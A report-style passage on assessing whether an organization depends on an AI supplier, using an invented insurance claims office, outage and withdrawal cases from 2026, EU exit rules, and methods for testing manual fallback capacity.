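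Verint's results suggest that changing supplier need not lower quality. Verint chose models from Alibaba and Amazon to replace Anthropic's. On its own customer service questions, the main replacement gave correct answers about 10 percentage points more often, with a 90% interval from 4 to 16. The old prompt worked well on the new models, and attempts to improve it brought no clear benefit. But Verint was replacing an old, small model, so newer ones could easily beat it. A company that uses the best model available may not find an equally good one from another supplier.

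### Three weeks without Fable 5

Customers received no notice when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The US government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company disabled both models that day but left its other models running.

Customers who bought the models through a cloud company lost access too. According to the news site The State of AI, this affected both Microsoft's customers and Amazon's, whose cloud service revoked access at Anthropic's request. Sessions in progress failed, and new requests went to a weaker model. The site adds that no contract offered a way around the order, because national security controls override commercial agreements. Buying the same model from two cloud companies would therefore not have protected a customer.

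The obvious response was to switch to another Claude model, such as Opus 4.8. That is about the easiest replacement possible, because the supplier, contract and connections stay the same. Even so, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every system that could call the withdrawn models, including through aliases and automatic routing. It also advised checking whether validation procedures, promises to customers or industry rules required a review before the switch.

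Nobody appears to have published a measurement of what customers lost. Gartner judged the immediate impact limited because Fable 5 was so new. CXM (2026), a customer service publication, quotes the British MP Alistair Carns as saying that British companies had been testing the model and hospitals had been piloting it. Tests and pilots suggest early adoption, and a hospital that loses a pilot can normally go back to how it worked before. The case is much better evidence of how suddenly a supplier can disappear than of how many organizations depend on one.

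Fable 5 was also somewhat different when it returned. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards, which blocked some cybersecurity requests and passed them to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Some users complained of new restrictions on biology questions and coding, and Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding tasks would also go to Opus 4.8. An organization that had waited for Fable 5 would have needed to re-evaluate it on July 1, much as if it were changing models. The claims office should add the time for re-evaluation to any R that relies on the supplier restoring service.

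### Three suppliers down on the same morning

A second supplier protects an organization only if the two are unlikely to fail together. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within a few hours.

| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:25 | 16:23 |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:00 |
| ChatGPT and Codex | Shortly before 15:00 | 16:55 |

Several outlets reported these times from the companies' status pages. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no acknowledgement from Google and no matching entry in its service history.

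No one has established a shared cause for the outages. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that Grok's owner blamed a failure at its Memphis computing centre and apologized to partners it did not name. Anthropic may have been one of them, since it rents all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. Anthropic described its own fault only as an infrastructure issue. ITPro also reports a theory among users that people leaving Grok and Claude overloaded ChatGPT. If so, a backup supplier may fail because other customers have chosen the same one.

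Coincidence is possible too, and the assessor can estimate how likely it is. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the two services' published uptime over 90 days as 99.64% and 99.4%. If their failures were independent, the time both were down would be:

0.0036 × 0.006 × 2,160 hours = 0.047 hours, or about 3 minutes in 90 days

The ChatGPT and Claude incidents on September 3 overlapped for about 90 minutes. If every overlap lasted that long, independent failures would produce about one every eight years. That is rare but not astonishing, especially since an overlap between any of several pairs of large suppliers could have made the news. Suppliers may also be more likely to fail at busy times of day, which would make overlaps more common even without shared equipment. The calculation can't establish the cause, but it shows that an organization shouldn't multiply two uptime figures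 and treat the result as a guarantee.

A second supplier, the usual remedy, probably did work for some pairs of suppliers that morning, although Cornelißen (2026) argues in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* that it did not. Suppose a payment service that can tolerate two hours below its minimum ran on Claude and could switch at once to an OpenAI model. It would have lost Claude at about 13:25 and carried on with OpenAI until nearly 15:00. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* reports that OpenAI applied a fix 34 minutes after opening its incident. Even if the fix had not helped, Claude was back by 16:23, so the service would have been down for about an hour and a half, within its limit. With Claude alone it would have been down for three hours, and having Grok as the backup would not have shortened that.

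The assessor should therefore ask each supplier which data centres and cloud companies it uses, and whether it has reserved capacity for the customer. Complete answers may be hard to get. ITPro lists Amazon, Google, Broadcom and Microsoft among the companies whose infrastructure Anthropic relies on, so even Google's models might share equipment with Claude. Cornelißen recommends a fallback that runs on different infrastructure and that the organization has already tried and can switch to without changing code. A model on the organization's own hardware is the most independent option. The claims office has a T of five days, so a shared failure of a few hours hardly matters to it, and the June withdrawal is the better scenario to plan for.

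### What EU law requires

DORA, the EU's resilience law for financial firms, requires firms to have an exit strategy for every technology service that supports a critical or important function. Under Article 28(8), a firm must be able to leave its supplier without disrupting its business, breaking financial rules or harming its service to clients. The firm must identify alternatives, plan how to move its data and services to another supplier or in-house, and test and review the plan periodically. Article 30 requires the contract to include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service.

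An AI model behind an insurer's claims service would come under these duties if the insurer classes claims as a critical or important function. The exit plan is useful evidence for an assessor, but it may describe only an orderly departure. A plan that relies on a six-month transition would not have helped on June 12, when Anthropic could not legally continue the service. DORA also requires contingency measures to keep the business running if the supplier fails, and the assessor should look for a separate plan for that case. British supervisors likewise expect banks and insurers to plan for a "stressed exit" as well as an orderly one.

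The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, gives customers in every industry a right to switch between providers of "data processing services", a term that includes most cloud computing. A provider may require at most two months' notice, and must then normally complete the switch within 30 days, or within seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From January 12, 2027, it may not charge for switching, although it may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

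The definition covers on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources and does not mention AI. It probably includes a model that customers reach through a cloud supplier's interface, but probably not a consultant's use of AI to produce a report. Under the Act, some of these duties do not apply to services mostly custom-built for one customer. The European Commission proposed further relief for tailored services in November 2025, so a firm should check the current text.

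Even where the Act applies, it reduces lock-in more than dependence, because it covers only part of what the claims office would need to change supplier. The office could take its uploaded files, its prompts and the assistant's outputs. It probably could not demand a fine-tuned model, because the right to export excludes material protected by the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets. Only providers of basic infrastructure, such as raw computing power, have to help customers achieve a comparable result with the new supplier. The office would still have to rewrite its prompts and re-evaluate its claims. The Act's time limits are also far longer than five working days.

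### Whether lock-in is weakening

The main evidence that lock-in is weakening comes from the models. Verint's old prompt worked on other companies' models, and Lindy was reportedly able to move everything. Shared standards are also making it easier to move the software built around a model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect models to tools, and *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) finds that it lowers switching costs. *GENESIS* (2026) describes a set of agents for research on mobile networks, with instructions kept in plain text files and logic in ordinary scripts. According to the paper, moving to another agent system would require translating between conventions but not rewriting the workflows. AI can also do some of the work of moving. In Kim's data, 43% of the code changes named an AI coding assistant as co-author.

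The opposing case concerns what a supplier provides besides the model. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* also argues that as the price of using models falls, suppliers will earn more from the memory, document stores and tool formats around them, and that these make leaving harder. A shared standard makes leaving easier only if developers follow it, and *Packaged, But Not Portable* (2026) finds that few plugins, which add skills and tools to an agent, conform to the common format. Until recently, a developer who had written a plugin for one company's agent had to restructure or duplicate it for another's.

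*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two cases. A company that writes its own software with AI owns the code and can change the model behind it fairly easily. One that buys finished software may become more dependent on its vendor as the vendor adds AI features that adapt to the company's habits and workflows. The argument is theoretical, but Kim's line counts are consistent with it, showing far more work for agents and fine-tuned systems than for projects that only send prompts.

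Both trends can affect the same organization, so the claims office should repeat its estimate every year and compare the individual costs as well as the total. Suppose that models become more alike, and the cost of rewriting prompts falls from $40,000 to $10,000 and of re-evaluation from $80,000 to $50,000. In the same year, the office connects the assistant to more of its programs, which raises the cost of reconnecting tools from $70,000 to $150,000. It also lets the assistant build up a memory of past claims, which raises the cost of rebuilding data from $90,000 to $170,000. The total rises from $400,000 to $500,000, and the supplier could now charge 42% more, up from 33%, before switching would save the office money.

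## Deciding whether the evidence shows dependence

The assessor's checks at the claims office gave conflicting results. Handlers do well on their skill tests, the manual covers most of the assistant's rules, and the continuity plan commits the office to settling 192 claims a day. Yet handlers settled only 22 claims by hand during a three-hour outage. To reach a verdict, the assessor has to decide which results count most and how to combine them.

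### Ranking the evidence

| Rank | Evidence | What it can settle | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measured withdrawal: a planned test, or an outage about as long as T | Whether the service stays above M or gets back there in time | Staff have left since the test |
| 2 | Measured capacity and skill: people available times their tested rate, or a timed change of supplier | Whether a fallback could reach M | It leaves out queues, handovers and approvals |
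| 3 | Documents: procedures, contracts, registers | What the organization has arranged | Nobody has tried the arrangement |
| 4 | Surveys and usage figures | Where to look first | They contain no information about W |

When two results conflict, the higher-ranked one should normally take precedence, but its age also matters. For example, a withdrawal test run before eight handlers left is weaker evidence than a head count taken this morning.

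Showing that a fallback fails takes less evidence than showing that it works. A head count and a tested rate are enough to rule out working by hand at the claims office, but the office with 33 handlers needs a withdrawal test to confirm that it could reach its minimum. A plan that names no one also shows that nobody has arranged the fallback. If the plan does list names, they are weak evidence that the fallback would work until somebody calls those people.

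Usage figures come last because they describe only work done with the AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies individuals' use of AI models, similarly does not count someone as dependent if they function normally when the AI is unavailable, however much they use it.

Some indexes with "dependency" in their name also fail to measure what people can do by themselves. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes a "dependency ratio", which divides the quality of the AI's work by the quality of what people and the AI produce together. If the assistant alone gets 85% of settlements right and handlers with the assistant get 92%, the ratio is 0.92, which the paper classes as AI-dominated. With these accuracy figures, an office with 12 handlers and one with 60 would get the same ratio, because the formula leaves out unaided work. A high ratio is still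 a reason to test, since it suggests that handlers add little to the assistant's proposals.

### Why an average hides a missing part

Suppose the assessor scores five parts of the manual fallback out of 100: the manual gets 95, handlers' skill 92, the older software 100, supervisors 90, and staffing 37 (because 55 claims a day is 37% of the minimum). The average is high, at 83, but the office would settle only 55 claims a day because good software can't make up for missing handlers.

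A fallback's output is limited by its weakest necessary part. The office needs only one fallback that works, so when it has several, only the best one matters. The assessor should therefore list every route back to M and check each against T.

| Route | Result | Back to 150 within 5 working days? |
|---|---|---|
| The office's own handlers | 55 claims a day | No |
| Own handlers plus confirmed outside staff | 98 claims a day | No |
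| Hiring and training | 150 claims a day after about 23 weeks | No |
| Changing supplier without preparation | Back above 150 after 15 working days | No |

Every route fails, so the office depends on its AI. A tested standby model would get the office working again in three days and end its dependence on the supplier. To see whether the office depends on AI in general, the assessor excludes every route that uses AI and checks whether any of the others work.

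*When Not to Automate* (2026), a protocol for deciding which work an organization should leave to people, also separates such checks. One group of questions includes a 1-to-5 rating of the documentation, and another covers whether a manual backup exists and how many hours of downtime the organization can tolerate. This makes it harder for good documentation to hide a missing backup. But the backup question takes only a yes or no, so an organization could answer yes for a plan that nobody has tried. It would be more useful to record how many claims the backup handled and when.

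### Early and late signals and their innocent explanations

Early signals of dependence can appear while the service could still run without the AI, so the organization has time to act on them, but they are ambiguous. Late signals are stronger evidence, but they appear when people already find it hard to do without the AI, and fixing the problem then usually takes longer.

| Signal | Timing | Innocent explanation | Observation that would tell the two apart |
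|---|---|---|---|
| Steep rise in usage | Early | The AI is doing new, optional work | Whether output stays above M on a day without it |
| Closed junior posts | Early | Demand fell, or trainees now join another team | The number of people who can settle a claim by hand, compared with M |
| Untested manual procedure | Early | The AI has not failed since it arrived | Whether an outsider can follow the procedure |
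| Fewer changes to the AI's proposals | Early | The AI has improved | The share of planted errors that staff catch |
| Staff object to a test | Early or late | Manual work is slow and dull | How long a few tasks take by hand |
| Failed withdrawal test | Late | Expired passwords or an unusually hard week | Whether the office passes once it has fixed the fault |
| Known fault tolerated | Late | Staff can correct the errors cheaply | Whether a worse fault would make the manager switch the AI off |
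| Postponed switch-off | Late | A better replacement arrives next month | What people did with the extra time |
| Accepted price rise | Late | The AI is still worth more than it costs | Whether leaving would have been cheaper |

An early signal of dependence is a good reason to run a test. After a late signal, the organization also needs a recovery plan, even if the assessor is still checking whether the signal has an innocent explanation.

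Counting signals is a poor way to combine them because several can have the same cause. If one budget cut closes the junior posts, ends the training course and cancels the agency contract, the assessor sees three signals of a single decision. It is better to work out how the cut affected W.

### Two offices with the same usage

A neighboring office, also invented, belongs to another insurer and has 12 handlers who settle 300 claims a day with the same assistant. Its minimum is also 150. But 18 of its former handlers now work elsewhere in the building and can return to claims on the day the AI fails. In a two-day withdrawal test, the 30 trained handlers settled an average of 156 claims a day, or 5.2 each.

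| | Claims office | Neighboring office |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted output (A) | 300 | 300 |
| Share of claims that use the AI | 100% | 100% |
| Minimum acceptable output (M) | 150 | 150 |
| Tolerable interruption (T) | 5 working days | 5 working days |
| Trained people available that day | 12 | 30 |
| Claims each, by hand | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Unaided output (W) | about 55 | 156 |
| Recovery time (R) without AI | about 23 weeks | None needed |
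| Verdict | Dependent | Not dependent |

Without the assistant, one office would process 245 fewer claims a day and the other 144 fewer. Both losses are large, but only the claims office would fall below its minimum and stay there.

The neighboring office's margin is thin, and the test lasted only two days. If chance alone explains the differences between days, the margin of error is about 17 claims, so true unaided output could be as low as 139. That would leave the office 11 claims short, but the verdict would be the same because three more handlers could make up the difference. Four retired handlers have confirmed that they could start within three days.

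### A year of falling unaided output

The neighboring office has run the same two-day test in each of the past four quarters.

| Quarter | Claims a day with the AI | Trained people available | Claims each, by hand | Unaided output (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 36 | 5.3 | 191 |
| 2 | 300 | 34 | 5.3 | 180 |
| 3 | 300 | 32 | 5.2 | 166 |
| 4 | 300 | 30 | 5.2 | 156 |

Usage is flat all year. No quarter's result is more than 14 claims below the one before, and the margin of error on the difference between any two of these tests is about 26 claims, so a manager who compares each test only with the previous one would never see a clear change.

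By the third quarter, W has fallen by 25 since the start of the year, still just inside the margin. By the fourth, it has fallen by 35. A straight line fitted to all four results falls by about 12 claims a quarter, with a 95% interval from 4 to 20. The office can now call this growing dependence, though it is not yet dependent.

A reasonable rule is to use that term when the gap between W and M has shrunk by more than the margin of error over at least three tests, and would close before the organization could restore it. If W keeps falling by 12 a quarter, it will be about 144 next quarter. The four retired handlers could cover the shortfall for only two quarters. Training replacements takes about that long, so the office should start now.

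The office could have acted sooner by looking at the head count, which has no sampling error. Losing six trained people explains about 32 of the 35-claim drop. The other 3 come from a change from 5.3 to 5.2 claims per person. That change is well within the margin of error, so these tests are not evidence of skill erosion.

The rule will sometimes raise a false alarm. A firm that tracks 40 stable services for a year should expect about one to show a significant fall by chance, so it should repeat the test before spending much on a remedy. The rule uses the gap because M can also change. If the neighboring office grew to 320 claims a day and its minimum stayed at half of normal, M would rise to 160, and the office would fall short of it without having lost any staff.

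### What managers' decisions reveal

A manager's decisions are more informative than survey answers about whether the office would cope without the assistant. The manager has to deal with the consequences of a decision, while a survey answer has no consequences for anyone.

Suppose the assistant underpays about three claims a day, and the manager leaves it running for a month while the supplier prepares a fix. If supervisors can catch those claims before payment, an office that could easily work by hand would also leave it running, so the decision alone doesn't show dependence. The assessor should ask how bad a fault would have to be before the manager switched the assistant off. If no fault would be bad enough, the office has lost practical control of the system.

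The organization's treatment of other software is a useful comparison. If it took an ordinary program offline within an hour for a similar fault but left the AI running for a month, the assessor should find out why. The reason may simply be that the AI brings in more revenue per hour.

Price rises are harder to interpret. The claims office could accept an increase of up to about $200,000 a year just because moving would cost more. Accepting a much larger increase suggests that the office can't leave, or that nobody has compared the costs. Reluctance to give up the AI is ambiguous in the same way as the refusals of METR's developers, who may only have disliked working more slowly.

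### How the Pentagon gave up Claude

The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 involved reluctance and missed deadlines. Either could mean that the military depended on Claude or only that people preferred it.

There is good evidence that the Pentagon had no quick replacement for Claude in classified work at the start of the year. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorized in classified settings. The official, chief technology officer Emil Michael, recalled the department's leaders realizing that they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

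Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) describes a March 6 memo that let units apply to keep using Claude past the removal deadline if critical national security work had no viable alternative. CBS News reported that the systems losing Anthropic's AI included some used for nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense. The head of one contractor told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

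Other evidence fits usefulness better than dependence. An official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rivals were "just behind" in specialized government applications. A model that is slightly behind may still be good enough to keep a service above its minimum. Air Force Times also reported that people were delaying the switch because they expected the Pentagon and Anthropic to settle, which would make sense even if they could switch the next day. Some staff went back to querying large datasets by hand in Excel, so those tasks could continue without AI, though perhaps much more slowly.

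The missed deadline is weaker evidence of dependence than it looks, because the deadline had moved. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon dropped Claude more than a month late and that nobody had explained why. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, citing the BBC, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. The original six months ended on August 27. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the March memo allowed 180 days, until September 2, and a nearly identical memo of April 2 restarted the count, moving the deadline to September 29.

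The April memo no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", so a change in legal wording may have prompted it. On October 5, at most about a week after the final date, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude.

Changing supplier took months, but less time than the contractor had feared. On September 10, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and that work on Maven, a platform for intelligence and targeting, had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. Michael had an interest in presenting the move as a success, just as in March he had an interest in stressing the danger of relying on Anthropic.

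Preference for Claude and hope of a settlement probably explain most of the deliberate delay. Dependence on one supplier better explains the long phase-out of classified systems, because a wartime intelligence service could hardly wait months for a replacement. That conclusion is tentative because Claude kept running during the change, so nobody saw what would have happened to a service without it, and the minimum those services needed is not public. The number of exemptions units requested would be useful evidence, since units had to claim in each request that no alternative existed. The case does not show whether the Pentagon depends on AI in general, because other AI models took over the work.

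### Why smooth operation is weak evidence of safety

Managers often point out that the AI has run for years without serious trouble. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) offers a reason to discount this, but it is a preliminary economic theory paper with no measurements from organizations.

Each person in Meng's model has some cognitive capital (k), the ability to reason and check work unaided, and some cognitive debt (b), the AI-assisted work they could not reproduce, check or correct. Their output is:

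normal output = k × G

output under stress = (k × G′) − (κ × z × b)

G is the boost from AI, and G′ is the smaller boost when the AI fails or meets a task beyond its ability. z is the severity of the shock, and κ sets how much debt hurts. Debt appears only in the second equation, so two offices with equal capital and very different debts would have identical records until something went wrong.

People in the model estimate the risk of a crisis from how often they have seen one. After each quiet period, they reduce their estimate by a fixed share. If they start at 30%, as in Meng's simulation, and reduce it by a tenth each quarter, the estimate is about 13% after two quiet years. Because they feel safer, they hand more work to the AI, which reduces their capital and adds to their debt. The true risk rises with the ratio of debt to capital and eventually exceeds their estimate.

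That result depends on strong assumptions. Meng notes that people who fully understood the process would not necessarily lower their estimates. Debt has to grow faster than ordinary practice rebuilds skill, and the proof leaves out deliberate training, which would slow or reverse that growth. In the model, the risk of a crisis depends on debt and on how concentrated the AI market is, but not on how good the AI is. Meng also sets aside the possibility that people learn from AI, although some of the studies described earlier found that they do.

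The equations also show, with few of these assumptions, that normal output contains no information about debt. Rohde has a similar idea, capability masking, and adds that the hidden loss can include the ability to diagnose unfamiliar failures and train successors. Two years without incident are therefore good evidence of the supplier's reliability but poor evidence about W.

Meng also describes a "false-correction loop", in which people under pressure to maintain output respond to an AI failure by using more AI. An assessor can look for this in the records of the last serious fault. If the office responded by adding a second model to check the first, that may have reduced errors, but it did not improve W.

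### Gaming, cost and better AI

People will try to improve any indicator that affects their pay or reputation, and many indicators are easy to improve without changing anything important. A manager can put a new date on the manual. Handlers can raise the override rate by changing a comma in each proposal. A team that wants more staff can work slowly in a test so that W looks low.

The hardest figure to fake is the number of claims that randomly chosen handlers settle acceptably by hand on a day they did not choose, as judged by reviewers who don't know who did the work. Even this figure becomes less reliable if handlers earn a bonus for it, because they will practice the kinds of claims that appear in the test. The organization should use the results to decide where to spend money on the fallback, not to set individual pay.

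Testing also reduces output. The neighboring office's four tests delayed about 1,000 claims in a year, or 1.4% of the 75,000 it settles. If the tests are what keeps its unaided output at 156 claims a day instead of 55, they let it settle 101 more claims on each day without AI. That gain would offset the delays if the office lost AI for 12 working days (about as long as the Claude withdrawal in June 2026) roughly every 14 months, or for three months once every six years.

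This calculation includes only delayed claims. It omits fines and lost customers, which could justify testing more often, and the disruption to other departments when their staff return to claims for two days.

A more serious objection is that better AI may make manual fallbacks pointless. If models keep improving and become easy to swap, an office might replace a failed one in an hour, and paying people to practice old methods would be a waste. This is a good argument when the office loses only one supplier. An office that has repeatedly switched models within its T can reasonably let its manual fallback shrink.

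But better models don't protect an office from an order to stop using AI, or from a flaw that all the available models share. The US order of June 2026, for example, applied to two of Anthropic's most capable models. Better AI can also raise M, as customers come to expect faster settlements. For some work, such as checking every payment at a bank in milliseconds, no realistic number of people could reach M. The useful fallback in such cases is fixed rules or a slower service, and the organization should test that instead.

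### What to do after the verdict

| Verdict | Usual response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not dependent, and W is steady | Keep using the AI and repeat the test | An office with 45 trained handlers |
| Not dependent, but W is falling toward M | Rebuild capacity early | The neighboring office trains six replacements |
| Dependent on one supplier | Add a substitute | The claims office pays $190,000 to set up a standby model |
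| Dependent on AI in general, but a long loss is unlikely enough to accept | Accept the risk in writing | Senior managers record the reason, an owner and a review date |
| Dependent on AI in general, and the risk is unacceptable | Rebuild capacity or limit use | The claims office hires 21 handlers or takes on less work |
| Unclear | Run the cheapest test that could change the verdict | The office times a move to a second model |

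The record of an accepted risk should include W, R and what the office would tell its customers, so that a later manager can see whether the reasons still hold.

Rebuilding capacity is easiest while experienced people are still available. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Ford put 350 experienced engineers, some of them former employees, on quality work after automated checks fell short. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* (2026) lists IBM and Commonwealth Bank among companies that reversed AI-driven job cuts. Like Klarna, these companies rehired while their AI was still running, so their decisions don't show whether they could have worked without it.

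Limiting use can mean keeping the AI out of one step or refusing work that the fallback could not support. This can substantially reduce output. The claims office's minimum is half its normal output, and its confirmed fallback can settle 98 claims a day. The office would have to cut its normal output from 300 claims a day to 196 for the fallback to meet that minimum. Reserving some claims for manual work would reduce output less and keep handlers in practice, but it would not fill the staff shortage.

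A remedy for one weakness can make another worse. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes how detailed explanations meant to help people judge an AI system's advice can overload them until they accept it without checking. Similarly, a claims manager with a working standby model may feel safe enough to let three more handlers go. The office would still be protected against losing its supplier, but its output without AI would fall from 55 claims a day to about 41.
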